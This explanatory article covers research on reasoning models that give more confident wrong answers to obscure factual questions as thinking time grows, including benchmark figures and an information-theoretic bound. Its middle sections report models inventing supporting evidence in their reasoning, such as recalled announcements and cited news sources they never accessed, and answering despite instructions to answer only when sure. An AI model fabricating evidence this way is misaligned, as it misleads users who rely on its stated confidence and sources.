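# When longer reasoning makes AI models confidently wrong on unfamiliar problems

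## Thinking time, missing knowledge and stated confidence

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Users can have it write more steps, which usually raises the share of right answers on problems in mathematics, programming and science. On some questions, however, accuracy stays the same while the model answers more often and with more confidence.

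In one example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025, what year John Mylopoulos, a professor at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The model had no search tool, and the prompt told it to answer only if it was sure. On the low effort setting, it wrote a few lines of reasoning, considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, and answered "I don't know". On the high setting, its reasoning was many times as long and went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005". It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

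Raising the same setting helps a great deal on hard mathematics. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rises from 42.1% at low effort to 92.1% at high. The question is why the same change also turns a harmless "I don't know" into a wrong date.

### Where the long chains come from

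A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. This lets it write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. "Thinking time" here means the computation a model uses on one question before answering, usually counted in reasoning tokens. Researchers also call it test-time compute or inference compute.

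The Chinese company DeepSeek described how such a model learns to write long chains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format; nothing in the rule concerned the quality of the reasoning. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with each attempt scored against its own group:

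$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, the other 12 get 0, and all have the required format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's reasoning chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

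If one of the 12 failed attempts had been "I don't know", it would have scored −0.58, the same as a wrong number. This does little harm on a mathematics problem, where the answer can be worked out, but a model trained this way gets no practice in stopping when it can't be. It is uncertain how far this explains the behavior of other models, because DeepSeek itself added later training stages with other kinds of reward, and other developers may well score abstentions differently.

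### Three ways to add thinking time

The simplest way to control how long a model thinks is a setting. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to respond to a keyword in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", and a higher level makes the average chain longer. Other models take a budget in tokens instead. By October 2026 there were more levels to choose from, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) lists low, medium, high, "xhigh" and "max". Its prompt asks a model to choose its own level for a task, and explains that long thinking often decides whether a hard task succeeds but is wasted on an easy one. That advice is reasonable for most work, but it leaves out hard questions on which long thinking is also wasted, like the one about Mylopoulos.

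Current models still gain from higher reasoning effort on tasks where they have material to work on. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a 210-task test of AI agents on the data work of large companies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 on low effort, 45.1 on medium, 47.6 on high and 51.8 on extra-high. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did not improve from the second of their three effort levels to the third. Gemini scored 18.3, 26.9 and 26.2, and Qwen scored 21.1, 26.3 and 24.4.

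Researchers who work with open models have a cruder method. A reasoning model ends its chain with a special marker and then writes its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked that marker and added the word "Wait" to make the model keep reasoning, a method they call budget forcing. In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. On the 2024 AIME, budget forcing raised the score of their model, s1-32B, from 50% to 57%. The test has only 30 problems, so the model solved 17 instead of 15, which is thin evidence for a general effect. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

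*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) is more skeptical. In its tests, s1 improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in this set-up to the experimenter cutting reasoning chains short, which lowers accuracy at the start of the curve. A rise from that lowered accuracy to the model's normal performance is no evidence that thinking past the normal length helps.

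The last method, self-consistency, draws many separate chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it and found that 40 chains per question beat a single chain on arithmetic for all four language models tested. An early guess in a long chain shapes the reasoning that follows, but chains drawn in parallel can't influence one another. If "I don't know" is the most common result, it becomes the final answer. Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Drawing 15 chains instead of one left its accuracy on obscure facts unchanged and cut its wrong answers by around 5 percentage points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, about 80% of the wrong answers that disappeared had become abstentions.

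None of these methods changes the model's weights or adds outside information, so how much they can help depends on what the question requires.

### What "novel" can mean

When people say that a model does badly on "novel" or "unfamiliar" questions, they could mean any of at least three situations that call for different responses.

**The model never learned the fact.** A closed-book question, which the model must answer from its training alone, may depend on a fact that nobody could infer. The standard example is an obscure person's birthday, because knowing a thousand other birthdays does not help. Zhao and colleagues call these arbitrary facts and model each as a random draw in which every candidate answer is equally likely and other questions give no hint. If the training data did not contain the fact, the question is information-limited, and they prove that more computation cannot supply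 the missing information. The good outcomes are to look the fact up or to abstain.

Some questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. For example, a question might give a train's speed and ask for the travel time without giving the distance. Searching would not help. Thinking longer may help the model notice the problem, but any number it gives would be made up.

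**The problem is new, but the model can work out the answer from information it has.** Examples include fresh competition problems and a question from FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts. The question asks who would have been prime minister on Princess Diana's tenth birthday if she had been born three years earlier. Probably few people have ever asked that, but answering it takes only her birth date (1 July 1961), simple arithmetic and a list of British prime ministers. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it reached July 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Such a question is compute-limited, meaning that the model has enough information but has not yet worked out the answer.

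This distinction is not always easy to apply, because it depends on the model and its tools as well as the question. A larger model may have learned a date that a smaller one never did, and a search tool can turn an information-limited question into a compute-limited one. It is also hard to tell from a model's answers whether it never saw a fact or saw it but failed to recall it with little thinking time.

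### Confidence and how to score it

Experimenters get a model's stated confidence by asking for it: give an answer, and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right. The model is calibrated if those numbers match how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are correct. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, use the standard measure of the mismatch, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

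$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers overall.

If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 40%, and three in each group are right, accuracy is 60% in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.30 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. Without the grouping, the model would look almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%, because underconfidence in the second group offsets most of the overconfidence in the first.

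ECE has a weakness that matters for unfamiliar questions. An easy test can't expose a model that states the same high confidence in every answer. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. On a test where it is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero. On a test where it is right 30% of the time, its ECE is 0.60. On both tests, its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

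Real models show something close to this pattern. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five benchmarks. The models were well calibrated on the two oldest, ARC-Challenge (2018) and MMLU (2020), where they score high, but badly calibrated on three newer ones, including SimpleQA. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE is 0.90 minus its accuracy (as long as accuracy stays below 90%), so the two have a correlation of exactly −1 across benchmarks. The correlation was −1 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These correlations rest on only five benchmarks, and a model could get −1 even if its stated confidence varied somewhat. Still, a low ECE on a test that a model has nearly mastered is poor evidence about its confidence on questions it cannot answer.

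### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". The wrong-answer share is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by only the questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers instead of abstaining when it has no right answer to give. The table applies both measures to invented results for one model on 100 questions at two effort levels.

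| Effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20/100 = 20% | 20/80 = 25% |
| High | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50/100 = 50% | 50/80 = 62.5% |

At high effort the model attempts 30 more questions and gets all of them wrong. Accuracy is 20% in both rows, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show them as tied.

Real models with equal accuracy can also differ this much in how often they give wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 closed-book questions to 36 models and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, including those graded "partially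 correct". GPT-5 therefore got roughly 49% of all questions wrong, and Grok 4 roughly 39%. The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on it with only 36% accuracy because it got fewer questions wrong.

Papers use different names for these measures. The "hallucination ratio" of Zhao and colleagues and the "hallucination rate" in the gpt-oss model card are both wrong-answer shares. In the model card, OpenAI reports a rate of 91.4% for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, with 6.7% of answers right. By the definition used here, the model's hallucination rate would be 98%.

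Abstention also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure. The same instruction made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of questions, so the researchers had to drop it for those two models. Comparing effort levels is therefore useful only if the prompt stays the same.

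## Obscure facts recalled without search

The question about John Mylopoulos comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues varied the thinking time of 14 reasoning models and gave them no outside help. Every model came out in 2025, and the researchers ran them between June 2025 and March 2026.

They drew 800 short questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Another 600 came from FACTS Parametric, whose questions cover things many people want to know and are often worded like web searches ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died, so a model has to recall the year and then match it against the band's albums. Longer reasoning can therefore do more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA, where the model mostly either recalls the fact or doesn't.

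The researchers increased thinking time differently depending on the model. They ran five OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort, and xAI's Grok-3 mini at low and high, its only levels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro got budgets of 256 to 2,048 thinking tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 1,024 to 4,096. The other five were small open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three "distilled" models that DeepSeek made by training existing small models on text from DeepSeek-R1. For these, the researchers used budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

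GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 of these grades by hand and disagreed with two.

Twelve of the models were told to answer only when sure. The other two, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were asked for the answer without that instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4 was also told to use up its whole thinking budget. Each of these two models can still be fairly compared with itself at another effort level, but their wrong-answer shares can't be fairly compared with those of the other twelve.

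### Flat accuracy, more wrong answers

o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its thinking and gained less than 2 percentage points. Even on FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained only 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort. They gained nothing more at high effort, although their chains more than doubled in length again. In the small open models, accuracy fluctuated as the researchers added more "Waits".

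Wrong answers became much more common in four of the five OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The paper prints these increases with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, since it also describes a rise from 20.1% to 41.4% as a 21.3% improvement. On a sample of 800 questions, chance can easily move a share by 2 or 3 points but is very unlikely to move it by 9 or more.

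It is possible to work out roughly what GPT-5 got in return for its extra wrong answers. At low effort it answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly, and declined the remaining 43.7%. When it did answer, then, it was right about 74% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions that the model attempted:

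$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number of abstentions. GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. With a constant F-score, a 9-point rise in the share of wrong answers means that accuracy can have risen by only 2 or 3 points. So at high effort GPT-5 answered 11 or 12 more questions in every 100, with a net increase of about 9 wrong answers.

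Some drop in the success rate is unsurprising, because a model that answers more questions has to answer harder ones. But the prompt told GPT-5 to answer only when it was sure, which should have kept it from answering questions it would get right about a fifth or a quarter of the time.

### Questions that the models had declined before

To find out where the new wrong answers came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two effort levels. When only one response was wrong, they checked whether the other was correct or an abstention. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. The figure was above 85% on the other two sets.

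The 95% is less striking given that gpt-oss-20b gives few right answers on SimpleQA at any effort level. A new wrong answer can only replace a right answer or an abstention, so most of the new errors had to come from abstentions. Some responses would also change between two runs at the same effort level, because the model picks its words partly at random. Still, the breakdown rules out the possibility that most of the new errors replaced right answers when the model thought longer.

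In two models, extra thinking reduced the share of wrong answers instead. Grok-3 mini's share fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES, though the FRAMES drop could easily be chance. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the distilled models, the share fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA as its average reasoning chain grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. But neither model recalled many more facts. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the wrong answers that Grok-3 mini stopped giving became abstentions, as did 88.8% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's. Even after improving, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave more wrong answers than two smaller open models in the experiment.

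Added thinking mostly changed how willing a model was to answer, making some models more willing and others less. The wording of the prompt also affected willingness. In a side experiment on SimpleQA, the researchers dropped the instruction to answer only when sure. The share of wrong answers was then above 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and above 90% for Qwen3-8B, and more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce errors. The number of facts a model could recall stayed about the same whether or not the prompt encouraged abstention.

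The experiment with 15 parallel chains suggests that the length of a single chain matters more here than total computation. Taking the most common answer lowered the wrong-answer share of all five models, including GPT-5 mini (by 8 points) and o3-mini, which had both given more wrong answers after one longer chain. As before, most of the errors that disappeared became abstentions. But on FACTS Parametric, two thirds of the errors that disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash became right answers. The researchers suggest that this model may know more, or that a Google model may have an advantage on questions that resemble web searches.

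### Evidence that the models made up

The long chains contain a lot of text that looks like checking. In the Mylopoulos example, gpt-oss-20b sets out to "research mentally" and tries 2008 and 2004. It notes that it has no internet access, then writes that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence named its first Fellows in 2001. This is false, since Mylopoulos became a Fellow in 1993, and it rules out the correct year near the start of the chain.

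The model then considers 2005, goes back to 2008, and settles on 2005. Next it produces a series of claims to support that answer. It "recalls" reading an announcement, suggests that his CV may list the award under 2005, and quotes his entry in the association's list of Fellows, including his university and country. It also estimates how many people became Fellows in each year. Several times it returns to the instruction to answer only when sure, and each time it produces another supposed memory and counts it as confirmation.

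Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when the researchers asked how large a bond secured the financier Jeffrey Epstein's release from a Florida jail in July 2006. With 256 thinking tokens, it planned how to look for the figure, ran out of budget and answered "I don't know". With 512, it reported that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all put the bond at $2 million. It had no access to any of these sources, and the bond was $3,000. Gemini shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so the original chain may have been worded differently.

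An example from FRAMES is harder to classify. The question asks for the main villain of the game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer. At high effort, it assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, picked a 2014 game, and invented a villain called "The Ark", relying partly on a Wikipedia article that it could not have read. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, the earlier game is *Borderlands 2* from 2012, and the villain is Handsome Jack. Late in its reasoning, the model mentioned both correct dates and *Borderlands 2*, then went back to The Ark. It apparently had at least part of the missing information, but the extra reasoning brought this up only after the model had named The Ark many times.

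Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, after the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. To measure it, they located where the wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%.

These positions are relative to the length of the chain. Suppose a low-effort chain has 100 tokens and a high-effort chain has 800, in line with the more than eightfold growth on SimpleQA. The wrong answer would then first appear at about token 46 in the short chain and token 138 in the long one. The number of tokens after that point grows more, from 54 to 662. The wrong answer recurred after its first appearance, often with made-up details, and it recurred more often at high effort.

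It is unclear whether the invented details cause the model to answer. The measurement covers only wrong answers from one model. Right answers may well appear early and recur in the same way, and if so, the pattern would do little to explain errors. A direct test would be to remove the invented details from a chain of reasoning and check whether the model then declines to answer. The researchers say only that the traces are consistent with confirmation bias, and they leave the cause to later work.

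### When thinking helps recall

The two Gemini 2.5 models, which started from very small budgets, showed the clearest gains in accuracy. On SimpleQA, both improved by more than 6 points between 256 and 1,024 thinking tokens, but neither improved further at 2,048. They gained more on FRAMES, where with 256 tokens they often ran out in the middle of their reasoning, as they did on the question about Princess Diana's tenth birthday.

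When that happened, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to decline to answer. At the smallest budget, Flash declined 41.2% of the FRAMES questions and Pro only 25.6%, so Pro more often gave an answer it had not finished working out. As their budgets grew, Flash therefore gave more wrong answers and Pro gave fewer. Between 256 and 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors that Pro stopped making became right answers, so Pro had been short of computation on these questions. Grok-3 mini had instead switched to abstaining.

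Thinking can also help on SimpleQA when the baseline is no thinking. Zhao and colleagues ran six models with thinking off and then with thinking at a low setting. The table gives percentages of all SimpleQA questions, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
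| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

GPT-5 doubled its right answers and cut its wrong ones using an average of only 477 reasoning tokens. It must have learned many of these facts in training without being able to produce them immediately. Even a simple factual question can be compute-limited at first for a model like this, and probably becomes information-limited once the model has used a few hundred tokens to recall what it learned.

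The two small Qwen3 models got no more questions right with thinking, which suggests that they had never learned most of the answers. But with a little thinking they declined far more often, and Qwen3-8B's wrong-answer share fell by 47 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 instead answered more questions with thinking, many of them wrongly. Claude's prompt also changed, because only the version with thinking included an instruction to use its whole budget.

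Thinking longer can therefore help with facts, but the gains came early, and most of the settings users choose between lie beyond that point. The flat accuracy there is consistent with the researchers' proof that computation alone can't supply a missing fact, and with their finding that GPT-5 mini did gain from more thinking once it could search.

### Models of late 2026

Models have become much better at recalling facts and declining to answer since these experiments. The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark on which GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for accuracy when it launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis, the company where Jackson and colleagues work, runs it on new models as they appear.

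Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. They were meant to cover things only an expert in the field would know. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and another for the county of a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favor OpenAI's models if the wording suits them.

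A Gemini model grades the responses. Besides correct, incorrect and not attempted, it can mark an answer "partially correct": for the coal coke question, where the answer is 24.8, this would apply to "25". The main score, which can range from −100 to 100, is

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions. A model that declines everything gets 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch.

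Leaderboards usually give accuracy and hallucination rate, but the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is easy to work out from them. Take a model with 61.6% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It failed to answer 38.4% of the questions correctly, and 49.8% of those got a wrong answer:

$$0.384 \times 0.498 = 0.191$$

The model therefore answered 19.1% of the questions wrong, for a net score of 61.6 − 19.1 = 42.5. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 19.3%. It gave more than three right answers for every wrong one, so its hallucination rate of about 50% does not mean that half of its answers were wrong.

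The benchmark has two versions, and their scores are not comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Part of the question set is public, so a model could have seen some answers in training, but there is little sign of this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

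For two leading models, results are available at neighboring effort settings.

| Model | Version | Measure | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | Accuracy | 66% (xhigh) | 67% (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | Accuracy | 67% (xhigh) | 68% (max) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Net score | 44 (high) | 43 (xhigh) |

More effort made almost no difference in any of the three rows. Claude Fable 5.1 gained one point in both versions, but the versions share many questions, so the two gains are not independent evidence. GPT-6 Astra's net score was one point lower at the higher effort setting. It may have given slightly more wrong answers or slightly fewer right ones, but a difference that small may not be meaningful.

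Astra's factual scores can be compared only between high and xhigh effort, where they don't change. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, doesn't change on that step either, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra gains from effort on other tasks but not on facts. Astra scores 43 on the index at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high, 55 at xhigh and 57 at max, so almost all of the gain comes between low and high. The 2025 models also began to give many more wrong answers in that range, which the comparisons between top settings don't cover.

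The evidence is better on how much guessing differs between models at the same setting. At max effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol therefore answered nearly every question that it should have declined. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it did not lose right answers by being more cautious. Since both models ran at their highest setting, the difference must come from something other than effort level, most likely a change in training.

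On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort currently has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46. The gap between Fable's accuracy and its net score means that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one roughly two thirds of the time. Gemini's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Gemini answers fewer questions correctly than Fable, but someone who can't check the answers would probably be better off with it.

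At high effort, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists for version 1.1, at 4%. But it is not among the top three by net score, and third place has 46 points. With so few wrong answers to subtract, its accuracy must be below about 49%, so it must leave around half of the questions or more without a full answer. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. The lowest rate Jackson and colleagues list for version 1 is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason before answering.

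Argon's 4% at high effort shows that a model can think for a long time and still decline most of what it doesn't know. Longer thinking therefore doesn't have to cause the increases that Zhao and colleagues found. Measuring how far those increases persist in late-2026 models requires each model's counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at both low and high effort, not just a score at the highest setting.

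## Why more computation cannot supply a missing fact

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

If the training data never mentioned the date, it seems obvious that thinking longer would not have helped. Zhao and colleagues formalized this intuition as a theorem, which they offer as an explanation for why accuracy stayed flat in their experiments. The theorem holds for any model whose weights stay fixed while it answers, so it applies equally to the models of 2025 and late 2026. Models differ only in how many facts they have learned.

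The theorem is easiest to state for arbitrary facts like this one, an idea Zhao and colleagues took from Kalai and colleagues. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, and there is no pattern a model could learn instead of the date itself. Kalai and colleagues show that this arbitrariness causes errors even for facts that were in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that data, a model that has had only its initial training on text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

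### How the proof works

Zhao and colleagues treat thinking as a series of queries to a fixed model. In each round, a procedure picks a query based on the question and everything written so far, and the model returns a response. After $k$ rounds, the procedure turns the transcript of queries and responses into a final answer. This description covers both a single long chain of reasoning and a vote over many chains. The procedure may also use the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers, but it cannot consult anything outside the model.

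Call the question $c$, the correct answer $A$, the trained model $M$, the transcript $T$ and the final answer $R$. They form a chain:

$$A \longrightarrow M \longrightarrow T \longrightarrow R$$

The truth can affect the model because the training data may contain it. It can affect the transcript only through the model, because the procedure picks each query from the earlier text and the model computes each response from that query. The final answer depends only on the question, the transcript, and perhaps some random choices.

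If the training data don't mention Kalai's birthday, training would produce the same model whichever day in October it fell on. The probability that the model writes any given chain of reasoning would also be the same, so no procedure could do well for two different dates, however long it ran.

To make this precise, the proof uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. An unknown birthday carries $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits of uncertainty, and learning which half of the year it falls in removes about one bit. A standard result called the data-processing inequality states that information can be lost along a chain like this one but never gained:

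$$I(A;R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;M \mid c)$$

The final answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the transcript does, and the transcript cannot contain more than the model does. This limit does not depend on the number of rounds $k$, so it is the same for ten reasoning tokens as for ten million.

### A bound for birthdays

Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. With $m$ equally likely answers,

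$$\Pr[R \neq A \mid c] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;M \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

Abstentions count as errors here. For a birthday, $m$ is 365. In base 2, $\log 2$ is 1 and $\log 365$ is 8.51, so a model with no information about the date must have an error rate of at least $1 - 1/8.51$, or 88%. With one bit of information, the minimum is $1 - 2/8.51$, or 76.5%.

These minimums are loose. A model with no information can't do better than picking a date at random, which is wrong 99.7% of the time. The looseness comes from the $\log 2$ term, which matters most when there are few possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the minimum error rate with no information comes out as zero, although a blind guess would be wrong half the time.

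The bound also does not account for how the information is distributed. Suppose a model knows only which half of the year each person was born in. It has about one bit per birthday and gets about 0.5% of dates right. If it instead knows the exact dates for 12% of people and nothing about anyone else, it still has about one bit per birthday on average, but it gets about 12% right. Real models are probably closer to the second case, because documents tend to give a birthday in full or leave it out.

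Few real questions have equally likely answers, however. The year in which John Mylopoulos became a Fellow has to fall within his career, and some years are more plausible than others. Zhao and colleagues cover such cases with a more general version of the bound:

$$\Pr[R \neq A \mid c] \;\ge\; \frac{H(A \mid c) - I(A;M \mid c) - \log 2}{\log m}$$

$H(A \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. If one answer is far more common than the rest, $H$ is small, and a model can score well by always giving that answer.

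### What the theorem leaves open

In mathematics, the question determines the answer, so $H(A \mid c)$ is zero. The right-hand side is then negative, and the bound rules out nothing. This is true even of unsolved problems, because entropy does not measure the work needed to find an answer. The large gains from longer thinking on competition mathematics are therefore compatible with the theorem.

Many questions, like the one about Pink Floyd and Picasso, need both knowledge and reasoning. More thinking can help the model recall the dates it has learned and match them. If it never learned one of the dates, that part of the question is information-limited.

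The theorem also limits only accuracy. A model that knows nothing about a birthday could decline to answer every time. It could also name a date and put its chance of being right at 1 in 365, which would be perfectly calibrated. Nothing in the proof explains why longer reasoning makes a model more confident or more willing to answer, and Zhao and colleagues say that they know this only from their experiments. But if a model does answer more often, the bound shows what it will cost:

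$$\text{wrong-answer share} \;\ge\; \text{share answered} - \frac{I(A;M \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For birthdays the model knows nothing about, the last term is 12%. If the model answers 20% of these questions at low effort, at least 8% of all its responses are wrong. If it answers 60% at high effort, at least 48% are wrong. The actual error rates would be close to 20% and 60%, because almost every guess is wrong.

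### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

Applying the theorem to a real model requires knowing which facts the model has learned, and wrong answers alone don't reveal this.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question, with thinking turned off. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model had to answer all four correctly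 in more than half of its gradable attempts.

By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With thinking at its default setting, 11–12% of the facts were stored but still not recalled. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-visited fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth. Thinking raised these shares by 11.3 and 20.1 points.

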